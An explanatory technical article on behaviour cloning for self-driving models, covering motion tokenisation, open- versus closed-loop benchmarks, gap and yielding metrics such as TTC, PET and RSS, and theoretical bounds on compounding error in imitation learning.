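# Does accurate next-step prediction make self-driving models drive safely?

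## How does a car learn to drive by predicting the next movement?

Behaviour cloning trains a model to reproduce what a human driver did in each recorded situation. Engineers have tried it on cars since at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a vehicle on public roads. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a later attempt at NVIDIA with far more data and computing power. The team collected about 72 hours of driving and paired the camera images with the driver's steering command at that moment. They then adjusted a network until its steering came close to the human's, without writing any rules about lane markings or road edges.

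Behaviour cloning is now the dominant way to train driving models, according to *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from NVIDIA. This is largely because recordings of ordinary driving are far more plentiful than trials of dangerous encounters. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, therefore rates behaviour cloning as the most scalable source of training signal. Many newer models output positions instead of steering angles, and some of these use next-step imitation, which builds a path one short movement at a time, predicting each movement from what came before.

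### From a recording to a list of tokens

A language model predicts the next fragment of a word from the preceding text. Waymo's *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), for example, treats driving as the same kind of problem, which required a vocabulary of movements.

A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 5 metres between positions recorded twice a second. MotionLM divides the possible displacement per step, from 18 metres backwards to 18 metres forwards, into 128 bins about 28 centimetres wide, and does the same for sideways displacement. This range covers speeds up to 36 metres per second (about 80 miles per hour), which includes more than 99% of the dataset. Because speed changes little in half a second, each token stores the change in displacement since the previous step. The token means "no change" if the car covers the same 5 metres again, and "two bins shorter, nothing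 sideways" if the driver brakes and the car covers only 4.4 metres. Thirteen options each for forward and sideways changes are therefore enough, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 possible motion tokens. Eight seconds of driving become a sequence of 16 tokens. At each step, the conversion chooses the token that brings the rebuilt path closest to the next recorded position.

At each step the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, for every road user it is modelling. Write $a_t^n$ for the token of road user $n$ at step $t$, $A_t$ for the tokens of all $N$ road users at that step, $A_{<t}$ for everything before it, and $S$ for the scene: the map, the traffic lights and everyone's recent movements. The probability of a whole joint future is then a product over time steps and road users:

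$$p_\theta(A_1,\dots,A_T \mid S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{n=1}^{N}p_\theta(a_t^n \mid A_{<t},S)$$

The product over $n$ treats road users as independent within a single half-second step. Seff and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an unimpaired driver generally needs at least half a second to react and come off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. One step later, each road user's token can depend on what all the others have just done. The model needs this dependence to predict one driver giving way to another.

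*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula at a much larger scale. Its models use the past 5 seconds to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. They learned from 447,000 hours of driving by the safety drivers at the wheel of Waymo's test cars.

Training raises the probability of what actually happened. In practice the software minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability:

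$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(a_t^n \mid A_{<t},S)$$

A recorded token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the model gave it 0.05.

The term $A_{<t}$ contains different tokens in training and in use. During training, it contains the recorded tokens. If the model puts most of its probability on a swerve at step 3, the input at step 4 still contains the straight movement that the human made. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training more stable and lets a computer process all the steps in parallel. In use, there is no recording of the future, so the model samples a token, appends it to the history and predicts the next one. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difference for simulated traffic. The training objective scores $p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid H_t)$, where $s_{t+1}$ is the next state of the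 scene and the history $H_t$ comes from the log. The running simulator draws from $p_\theta(\cdot\mid \hat H_t)$, where the model's own earlier outputs make up more and more of $\hat H_t$.

### Forecasting, planning and simulating

How much this difference matters depends on the model's job. A forecasting model predicts where other people will go, and a separate planner uses the predictions. A bad forecast can mislead the planner, but it does not move the people it predicts, and the model soon starts again from fresh observations. A planner outputs the path that the ego vehicle, the car under the model's control, should follow, so its mistakes move the car. A simulated road user is a model that moves another car, cyclist or pedestrian in a simulation, and its mistakes change the scene that the others respond to.

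Seff and colleagues acknowledge that MotionLM, a forecasting model, shares the theoretical weaknesses of imitation learning, including compounding error, but report that it still produced strong forecasting results. They suspect that coarse tokens help by keeping small imprecisions out of the model's input. Their results are good evidence about eight-second forecasts that start from real observations, but provide little evidence about a planner, which has to start from wherever its earlier plans have put the car.

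A model trained to predict traffic can also be trained to plan. Baniodeh and colleagues first trained their models to predict the movements of everyone in the scene, then briefly trained them further to output plans for the self-driving car alone, with a rough route as an additional input. In simulation, the planner samples 128 possible futures for the car and picks one close to the others, with an adjustment that favours progress along the route. The car follows that plan for a tenth of a second before the planner starts over, so 30 seconds of driving take 300 decisions.

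Many planners don't use tokens. ChauffeurNet, described in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), predicts a series of future waypoints from a top-down picture of the scene. PlanTF, a comparison planner in *CaRL* (2025), outputs a whole trajectory by regression, meaning that it predicts the coordinates directly as numbers. Such a planner doesn't have to feed its own outputs back in while it produces a path. But the car follows only the beginning of that path before the planner runs again, from a position that depends partly on its previous output. The same question therefore arises, although the feedback comes through the car's movement instead of a list of tokens. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) treats this as one problem and applies the same remedy to token-based traffic models and to an ego planner that has no token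 vocabulary.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test scores a model's predictions on recorded situations, and the model's actions don't affect what comes next. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the model's actions, and they determine the next situation. nuPlan, a public benchmark made from real driving logs, offers both. *NuPlan* (2021) describes an open-loop task in which the planner proposes a trajectory at every moment and the benchmark scores it, while the recording plays on unchanged. In the closed-loop task, a controller steers the simulated car along the proposed trajectory, and the planner must continue from where the car ends up. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that a nuPlan scenario lasts 15 seconds.

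The usual open-loop score is displacement error, the average distance between predicted and recorded positions. With $y_t$ for the recorded position at step $t$ and $\hat y_t$ for the predicted one, the average displacement error is

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert_2$$

Forecasters usually produce several candidate futures, and minADE counts only the best of them:

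$$\mathrm{minADE}=\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t^{\,k}-y_t\rVert_2$$

Baniodeh and colleagues, for instance, condense 64 sampled futures into 12 and score only the one closest to the recorded path. This is fair when forecasting another driver, who might have turned either way, but lenient for a planner, which has to commit to one path. Both measures also ignore the direction of the error. A path 30 centimetres to the left of the recorded one has an ADE of 0.3 metres whether it takes the car closer to an empty verge or to a cyclist.

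A closed-loop test has to simulate the rest of the traffic. The simplest method is log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. *NuPlan*, citing earlier work, attributes the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation to traffic that cannot respond.

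Reactive agents are simulated road users that respond to the planner's car. In nuPlan, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) applies the formula only to vehicles and replays the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, because their behaviour is hard to model. The vehicles' responses are also limited. *nuPlan-R* (2025) shows a junction where the formula-driven car from the right always forces its way through, while a learned simulated driver in the same place yields. A planner's closed-loop score therefore depends partly on how the other road users are simulated.

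### Thirty centimetres off the line

Suppose a planner has learned to keep its lane from recordings of attentive drivers, but on a straight road it steers slightly too far to the right. The error barely affects the result of an open-loop test, where the next input is again a recorded view from the middle of the lane. On a real road, the next view comes from slightly right of the middle, and the planner steers too far right again. After a few seconds, the car is 30 centimetres from the line people drive and points slightly towards the edge. The drivers never let the car get there, so the recordings contain neither this view nor the gentle correction to the left. The planner may still steer back, since the view resembles others it has learned from. But it may also hold its course, and then the next view is even less like anything in the data.

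Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the model's own driving creates. Compounding error occurs when each mistake leads to less familiar situations, and so to larger mistakes.

In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues wrote that a network trained only on the human's driving would let the car slowly drift off the road. They therefore put extra cameras to the left and right of the central one on their recording car, and used a computer to generate more views that were shifted and rotated. They labeled each of these extra views with a steering command that would bring the car back to its proper position in two seconds.

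*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment that closely resembles the 30-centimetre example. The team, from comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, trained one steering model on recordings alone. Two others practised in simulators built from real driving video, where their own steering determined the next image. On held-out recordings, the first model had the lowest trajectory error, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. The team then started each model at small offsets from its normal lane position in 24 scenarios, on straights and bends, in a separate simulator called MetaDrive. The model trained on recordings alone settled into a good lane position in 5 of the 24 scenarios, while the other two did so in all 24.

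The test is small and covers only steering. The two successful models had also trained on synthetic images, which may have made MetaDrive's graphics easier for them to handle. Even so, they steered far better in the test than the model that did best on recordings.

### The question, stated exactly

A model with low error on recorded situations may not behave safely over tens of seconds of its own driving. The error is an average over histories that human drivers produced, while safety depends on collisions, gaps and giving way in histories that the model produces. The loss measures none of these.

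Covariate shift is one reason to doubt that accurate prediction makes driving safe. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) credits Ross and Bagnell with showing theoretically that the total error of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Some models may do better, and Baniodeh and colleagues found that failures in closed-loop simulation fell along with the training loss as they made the models in a single family larger.

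The other reason, which applies even if the model only encounters situations like those in its training data, is that cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives to the recorded token. Two models that both give it 0.9 have the same loss at that step, even if one spreads the remaining 0.1 over slightly slower versions of the same movement and the other puts it on a token that takes the car into a pedestrian.

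Such a model can learn safe driving only from recorded behaviour. Baniodeh and colleagues used only data from safety drivers as a quality measure, and a model that imitates careful people will copy much of their care. MotionLM shows some of this effect. When Seff and colleagues let the predicted movements of two road users depend on each other at every step, the rate of predicted collisions between them fell from 0.040 to 0.029, although no term in the loss penalised collisions. In one scene, a turning car that had been predicted to hit a crossing cyclist was now predicted to wait for the cyclist to pass.

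But this information is spread unevenly through the recordings. Suppose that in one token out of ten thousand, a driver brakes for somebody stepping into the road, and that a model gives the braking token a probability of only 0.01 every time. The loss on each of these tokens is 4.6, but they are so rare that together they add less than 0.0005 to the average loss per token.

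## What counts as giving way and keeping a safe gap?

A model can miss almost every emergency stop and still have a low loss, so a test of safe driving has to check whether the car left enough room for the people around it and let them go first when it should have. Room is fairly easy to measure from positions and speeds. Giving way is harder to measure because two cars can make the same movement when only one of them is yielding.

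### Gaps, near misses and crashes

The time gap is the number of seconds a following car needs to cover the distance to the car ahead at its current speed. With $d$ for the distance between the bumpers and $v_r$ for the speed of the rear car,

$$\text{time gap}=\frac{d}{v_r}$$

A car driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 30 metres behind another, has a time gap of 1.5 seconds.

Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their current motion. For one car following another, it divides the same distance by the difference in speed:

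$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{d}{v_r-v_f}\quad\text{if } v_r>v_f,\ \text{otherwise infinite}$$

If a car doing 20 metres per second is 30 metres behind one doing 15, the time to collision (TTC) is 30 / 5 = 6 seconds. If both are doing 20, the TTC is infinite, even with the bumpers a metre apart. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives an extreme case. A car at 10 metres per second follows 3 centimetres behind another at 9.99. The TTC is 3 seconds, so an emergency braking system that acts below 2 seconds would do nothing, even though the time gap is only 0.003 seconds. The TTC calculation leaves out the possibility that the driver ahead will brake, which is what a safe gap is for.

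nuPlan, the benchmark described earlier, requires a TTC above 0.95 seconds, according to *Driving is a Game* (2025). A planner closing on the car ahead at 5 metres per second fails only once it is within 4.75 metres. It can follow 2 metres behind at the same speed and still pass, and none of nuPlan's other closed-loop metrics measures following distance.

Post-encroachment time (PET) applies where paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the next one entering it:

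$$\mathrm{PET}=t_{\text{second enters}}-t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

If a cyclist leaves a patch of road at 3.2 seconds and a car enters it at 4.7 seconds, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.5 seconds. An analyst calculates PET from their actual movements, so it can be calculated only afterwards.

In log replay, some collisions are not the ego vehicle's fault, so benchmarks count only at-fault ones. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) counts a collision as at-fault if the planner should have been able to prevent it, for example by not driving into a stopped object. The planner scores 0 for any at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or for more than one with objects. It scores 0.5 for a single at-fault collision with an object and 1 otherwise.

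nuPlan uses the same three values and multiplies the rest of the scenario score by the result, as *Towards learning-based planning* explains. TTC only contributes to a weighted average, with 5 of the 16 points. An otherwise perfect planner therefore gets 0 if it hits a cyclist and 11/16, or 0.69, if it merely comes too close to one.

### How far back is far enough?

None of these measures includes how hard the cars can brake. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules that does, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), meant as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. The safe following distance in RSS is the shortest one at which the rear car can stop in time if the car ahead suddenly brakes.

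The calculation assumes that the front car brakes no harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$, during which it may even accelerate at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. It then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until it stops. The minimum distance is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

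where the bracket with a plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters. For an example, *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes driver models connected with UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. One has a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², and another brakes at 7.59 m/s². Suppose the rear car has the first model's values, the front car can brake at 7.59 m/s², and the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² before it reacts. With both cars at 20 metres per second,

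$$d_{\min}=7.00+0.12+35.71-26.35\approx 16.5\ \text{metres}$$

which is a time gap of 0.82 seconds. The two cars that were 3 centimetres apart would need 6.6 metres under the same assumptions.

RSS includes a proof that a collision can happen only after the distance has become unsafe, and that the rear car will stop in time if it responds as required from that moment. The proof holds as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed.

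But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a response time of 1 second, the required gap rises from 16.5 metres to 35. If the formula sets no limit on how hard the front car can brake, that car is in effect already stationary, and the gap is 42.8 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally on that assumption. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the choice of parameters as a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness. Two regulators could therefore accept the same proof and require very different gaps.

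### Why is giving way harder to score?

When one car follows another, the rear driver is nearly always responsible for keeping the gap. At a junction, responsibility depends on who has right of way. Under RSS, two cars on crossing routes are at a safe distance if the one without priority can still stop before it enters the other's route. If it can't, they are still safe if one is clearly ahead and the other could brake behind it. Otherwise, they are safe only if the range of times at which one car could reach a shared point doesn't overlap with the other's. This last test is similar to PET but uses possible arrival times instead of actual ones.

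One of the RSS rules is that "right of way is given, not taken", so a driver with priority may still have to yield. For example, a driver with a green light has to brake for a car stuck in the middle of the junction if there is enough distance to do so.

Responsibility under RSS also depends on when the pedestrian moves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light at a zebra crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed. If she steps out while it can still stop, it must do so, but RSS doesn't hold it responsible for hitting her if she steps out too late for it to stop. On a residential street, where she has priority, the car has to be ready for her to move even if she is standing still. If she accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at the same rate, she could cover 50 centimetres, so the car must be able to stay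 outside a circle of that radius around her.

The hardest thing to establish is what the other person would have done with no car there. When the cyclist cleared the junction 1.5 seconds before the car arrived, the car may have slowed down for the cyclist, or the cyclist may have seen it coming and pedalled harder to get out of its way. The PET is 1.5 seconds in both cases, but the car gave way only in the first. To tell them apart, an analyst would need to know how the cyclist would have ridden if the car hadn't been there, which no recording shows.

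A practical definition of giving way has to allow the ego vehicle some effect on other people, and somebody has to decide how much. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject as too cautious a rule that the vehicle must never make anyone else change speed. Under that rule, a car could change lanes only into a gap large enough that nobody else had to slow down or speed up, and it would block traffic in most places.

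### Stopping before a crossing

Even when it is obvious who should give way, the wrong plan can have the lower displacement error. Suppose a pedestrian is on a crossing that begins 20 metres ahead of the car's front bumper, and the recorded driver stops for her. Two planners propose different paths, and the table gives the front bumper's position in metres.

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Displacement error | Stays out of the crossing? |
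|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | 8 | 14 | 17 | 18 | – | yes |
| Plan A | 6 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 3.5 m | yes |
| Plan B | 8 | 14 | 19 | 24 | 2.0 m | no |

Plan A brakes early and stops well short, so its average error is (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 3.5 metres. Plan B matches the driver exactly for two seconds, then continues into the crossing at 5 metres per second without giving way. Its average error is lower, at (0 + 0 + 2 + 6) / 4 = 2.0 metres.

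A stricter limit on the error wouldn't fix this, because a plan with positions 6, 12, 15 and 16 has the same 2.0-metre error as Plan B but stops safely. The two plans differ in whether they cross the line at 20 metres, which isn't in the formula. Checking only whether a plan crosses that line isn't enough either, because if nobody were on or near the crossing, Plan B might be good driving and Plan A might stop for no reason.

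### Three standards that can conflict

After choosing a suitable measure, someone still has to decide which values are good enough. One standard is a threshold that the car must never break, such as a minimum time gap. Another is that the model should leave short and long gaps about as often as human drivers do. A third is human preference, where people judge how good the driving is.

A minimum-gap threshold conflicts with similarity to human driving because some people tailgate. Suppose 150 of 1,000 recorded drivers follow with a time gap of less than one second. A planner that matches all 1,000 exactly would break a one-second threshold 150 times, so a planner that always meets the threshold has to drive differently from some of the people in the data.

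In next-step imitation, cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts each movement with the same probability that people make it, so a perfect predictor, sampled many times, would tailgate as often as people do. That is desirable for a simulated road user, and the realism score for simulated traffic rewards it, but it is a poor goal for the ego vehicle.

Benchmarks often mix the standards. nuPlan's designers based their thresholds partly on the law and partly on natural human driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that NAVSIM v2, another planning benchmark, doesn't penalise a planner for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording broke it too. This is sensible if the human crossed a line to get round an obstacle, but it can excuse a planner for copying a bad habit. Thresholds alone don't discourage excessive caution,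 since a car that never moves will rarely break one. Some tests therefore penalise it, and Bench2Drive can multiply a score by 0.7 for driving too slowly.

Similarity to recorded driving can also stand in for human preference. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, argue that predicting tokens well is different from moving in the way people would prefer. Because having people rank simulated scenes with more than 100 road users is slow and expensive, they instead rank a model's outputs by how closely they resemble the recorded driving. Where the recorded driver tailgated, this ranking will tend to favour outputs that tailgate too, even if people would prefer a larger gap.

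### What do human raters prefer?

Waymo paid people to judge driving for a dataset of rare and difficult situations, such as debris on the road or cyclists losing control. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed rules work badly in such cases. Time to collision (TTC) is hard to calculate for a flock of birds, and a car may have good reason to go partly off the road in an emergency.

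The raters first find the earliest moment when the problem is visible in the camera images. An existing model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software reduces them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The raters choose three, at least one of which must be good driving, and score each from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for violating safety or traffic law or reacting too late, and 1 for braking unnecessarily or driving inefficiently. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults.

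By these rules, Plan A might lose a point for braking too much and get 9. Plan B would lose 2 points for safety and 2 for breaking the law, which leaves 6 before any discretionary deductions. These scores rank the two plans correctly, while displacement error does not. But Xu and colleagues regard a path that scores 6 or more as safe and feasible, so Plan B would still qualify unless the raters chose to deduct more.

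The raters also can't see how other people would have responded to a proposed path, because their display shows it alongside everyone else's recorded movements. For example, if the path would have forced a cyclist to stop, the cyclist on the screen keeps riding.

A new model's path won't exactly match any of the three rated ones, so Xu and colleagues compare them with a formula, the Rater Feedback Score. Each rated path has a zone around it at 3 and 5 seconds. A prediction inside the zone gets that path's full rating $s$, and one outside gets

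$$s\times 0.1^{\,m-1}$$

where $m$ is the forward or sideways error divided by the permitted error, whichever ratio is larger. The formula uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results for the two times, and never gives less than 4.

The zones are large. For a rated path that starts at 8 metres per second, they allow a forward error of about 3.4 metres at 3 seconds and 6.1 metres at 5 seconds. If the recorded stop at 18 metres had a rating of 10, a plan that was at 19 metres after 3 seconds and then stopped at 21 metres, one metre inside the crossing, would also get 10. The score measures how close a plan is to paths that people liked, so a plan can score well and still fail to give way.

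Xu and colleagues compared this score with displacement error for 19 systems submitted to their public leaderboard. Systems with lower errors tended to score higher, but the link was weak. WayNet had one of the lowest errors, 2.8 metres, but scored lower than most. HMVLM had a larger error than many, but its score of 7.74 was near the top.

The scores differ only slightly, from 7.54 to 7.99 across the six systems that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. As evidence that the score is meaningful, they report that a Waymo model's score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they added training on difficult situations, more cameras and several attempts per prediction. This shows that the score responds to changes that ought to help, but not that a higher-scoring car would have fewer collisions. The test is also open-loop, because realistic simulation of camera images would have taken too many resources.

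## Why can small errors grow over a long drive?

An open-loop test can't measure how much a mistake affects a whole drive. That effect depends on whether the model can get back to normal driving afterwards. Theorists have derived bounds on it that range from negligible to exponential in the length of the drive, mostly because they make different assumptions.

### One mistake and no way back

Take a drive of $T$ steps, and call a step bad if something is wrong, such as the car being out of its lane. The expert always takes the same action in the same situation. In situations from the expert's own drives, the imitator chooses a different action with probability $\varepsilon$. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the imitator's expected number of bad steps then exceeds the expert's by at most about $\varepsilon T^2$, and never by more than $T$.

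Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. The imitator makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. Suppose it is then completely lost and pays 1 at that step and every later one. Its expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\le\;\varepsilon T^2$$

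One factor of $T$ arises because the model can make a mistake at any of the $T$ steps, and the other because a mistake can make every later step worse.

At ten steps per second, a 30-second drive has 300 steps. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the chance of at least one mistake is $1-0.999^{300}$, or 26%. The bound $\varepsilon T^2$ on the expected number of spoiled steps is 90, or 9 seconds of driving. The exact sum is 41 steps. For a one-minute drive it is 149, so doubling the length multiplies that number by 3.6. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the expected number for the 30-second drive would be $\varepsilon T=0.3$.

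The difference between 90 and 0.3 is due entirely to what happens after the mistake. A driver who drifts 10 centimetres off line can steer back, but may not get the chance to recover after pulling out in front of a lorry.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

DAgger, an algorithm that Ross and colleagues published in 2011, collects data on how to recover from errors. The learner drives, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action he or she would have taken. The learner then trains on these labels and drives again.

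How much this helps depends on how much damage one action can do. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, express this with a recoverability parameter $\mu$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A standard result lets us compare the two drivers one step at a time. The learner's excess cost equals the sum, over the steps of its own drive, of how much worse its action is than the expert's would have been, assuming the expert drives from then on. Each term is at most $\mu$, and it is zero wherever the two agree. If they disagree with probability $\varepsilon'$ in the situations that the learner reaches, then

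$$\text{excess cost}\;\le\;\mu\,\varepsilon' T$$

With $\varepsilon'=0.001$ and $\mu=1$, the bound is 0.3, as before. If a mistake leaves the car out of its lane for two seconds, $\mu$ is 20 and the bound is 6 steps. If a mistake can ruin the entire drive, $\mu$ is 300 and the bound is 90 again.

Unlike $\varepsilon$, the error rate $\varepsilon'$ is measured in the situations the learner itself reaches, so DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in them. Experiments are needed to show whether such training improves real driving models.

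Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the quadratic cost without assuming that mistakes are recoverable? Rajaraman and colleagues proved that none can in general. They consider a world with a finite number $|S|$ of situations, where the right action may change from one time step to the next and the learner doesn't know how the world responds to its actions. For any learner with $N$ drives to learn from, there is a problem of this kind on which its expected excess cost is at least of the order of

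$$\min\left\{T,\ \frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}\right\}$$

This is true even if the learner can query the expert during those drives. In a situation it has never encountered, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads. Behaviour cloning already achieves the same rate when the expert is deterministic, so DAgger can't improve on it in the worst case. This is consistent with DAgger's own guarantee, which is also quadratic when $\mu$ is close to $T$.

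The ratio $|S|/N$ serves as $\varepsilon$ here. To reduce it to 0.001, the learner would need a thousand recorded drives for every distinct situation. No driving dataset comes close, so a driving model has to generalise from similar situations, which this analysis doesn't cover.

Knowing how the world responds helps a learner. For a learner that knows this exactly, Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm whose shortfall from the expert's performance grows at most as $|S|\,T^{3/2}/N$. At 300 steps, ignoring constants, this bound is about 17 times smaller than the bound for a learner without that knowledge. This result is a theoretical argument for using simulators, provided that the simulated traffic responds as real traffic would.

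### What changes with log loss?

Foster and colleagues analyse behaviour cloning with the log loss, which is the cross-entropy used to train token-based driving models. For a deterministic expert, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{excess cost}\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded drives, $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could choose from, and $R$ is the most that a whole drive can cost. The length of the drive doesn't appear.

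The length of a drive, $T$, can still affect the bound if its assumptions fail. One of the candidate models must behave exactly like the expert. The model should also use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, because with separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $T$. Finally, $R$ has to stay fixed as drives get longer. If the penalty is 1 for a drive that includes a crash and 0 otherwise, $R$ is always 1. If the penalty counts steps spent out of lane, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly, which is still slower than quadratic growth.

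The proof works with whole drives instead of single steps. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so minimising the log loss fits the distribution of whole drives. This limits the share of drives in which the imitator departs from the expert even once. Both face the same situations until the first departure, so this share is the same whether the expert or the imitator is driving. Covariate shift therefore adds no extra factor, and a departure can worsen the outcome of a drive by at most $R$.

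This result and the quadratic bound can both be right because the same error rate per step can come from mistakes in a few drives or in many. Suppose again that the imitator is wrong at 0.1% of steps, so that 1,000 drives of 300 steps contain 300 mistakes. If all 300 are in a single drive, only one drive in 1,000 goes wrong, and the average excess cost is at most $300\times0.001=0.3$ steps. If 300 drives contain one mistake each, the average could be as high as $300\times0.3=90$ steps. The quadratic bound remains correct for a given $\varepsilon$, but log-loss training controls the share of drives that contain a mistake, which is the more useful quantity.

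Foster and colleagues tested this with trained neural networks as the experts, and gave each imitator the same architecture as its expert so that a perfect copy was possible. The performance gap between imitator and expert didn't grow significantly with episode length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, and it grew only mildly in a simple top-down car game. It did grow in a task where the model had to close brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complex expert.

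Human driving meets the assumptions less well. People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and with a stochastic expert the bound falls with $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. Cutting it to a tenth then takes a hundred times the data. If penalties add up at every step, the number of drives needed can grow with $T^2$ again, even for a learner that can query the expert. Foster and colleagues show that the growth is linear if no single action can change the outcome much, for better or worse. If $R$ is fixed, the bound still doesn't depend on the length of the drive.

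A driving model is also unlikely to be able to imitate people exactly, since they may react to things that its input doesn't show. If even the best available model has an error rate of $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ per step, the standard guarantee for behaviour cloning gets an extra term of $RT\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$, so it again depends on the length of the drive. The bound can avoid this dependence only under a stricter definition of how close the best model must be to the people it imitates.

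The bound can also be too large to be useful. A network with one million parameters of 16 bits each has $\log|\Pi|\approx 11$ million. The 447,000 hours of driving that Baniodeh and colleagues used would make about 54 million drives of 30 seconds. Even if those drives were all independent, the bound on the extra probability of a crash would be 1.65, which is more than any probability can be. The count of possible models is a crude measure, and real networks generalise much better than it implies. The theorem is still useful for understanding how the error changes with the length of the drive, though it gives very little information about the size of the error.

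### When actions are continuous

A model can match a recorded token exactly but will almost never match a recorded steering angle exactly, so if every difference counts as a mistake, every drive contains one. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can estimate a smooth function to within $1/n$ after $n$ examples and still have probability zero of matching it exactly. The log-loss argument therefore doesn't help, and we have to ask how large the differences are and whether they grow.

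The table starts from an error of 1 centimetre in the car's position and follows it for 300 steps, or 30 seconds.

| What each step does to an existing error | One error of 1 cm at the start | A new error of 1 cm at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 2% | under 0.1 mm | 0.5 m |
| Leaves it unchanged | 1 cm | 3 m |
| Increases it by 2% | 3.8 m | 190 m |

If errors shrink by 2% per step, the total levels off at $1/0.02=50$ centimetres, where each step removes as much error as it adds. If errors grow by 2% per step, a single one-centimetre error becomes $1.02^{300}=380$ centimetres after 300 steps, about the width of a motorway lane. The 190-metre total for growing errors only means that the car left the road long before. Most of the growth comes late. The single error is 7 centimetres after 10 seconds, still below 20 after 15 seconds, when a nuPlan scenario ends, and 52 after 20 seconds.

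Control theorists call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die away, as in the table's top row. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that an imitator can be unstable even when it closely copies a stable expert.

A simplified version of the argument uses one number, the deviation $x$ from the right path. At each step the next deviation is $1.02x+u$ in one world and $-1.02x+u$ in another, where $u$ is the driver's correction. The expert knows which world it is in and cancels any deviation in one step, so the recordings contain no deviations and are identical in both worlds. A smooth imitator responds to a small deviation with roughly $u=kx$ for some number $k$. The deviation is then multiplied at each step by $1.02+k$ in the first world and $-1.02+k$ in the second, and for any $k$ at least one of these factors has an absolute value of at least 1.02. With no correction, the deviation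 grows by 2% per step in both worlds, while a perfect correction for one world more than doubles it at each step in the other.

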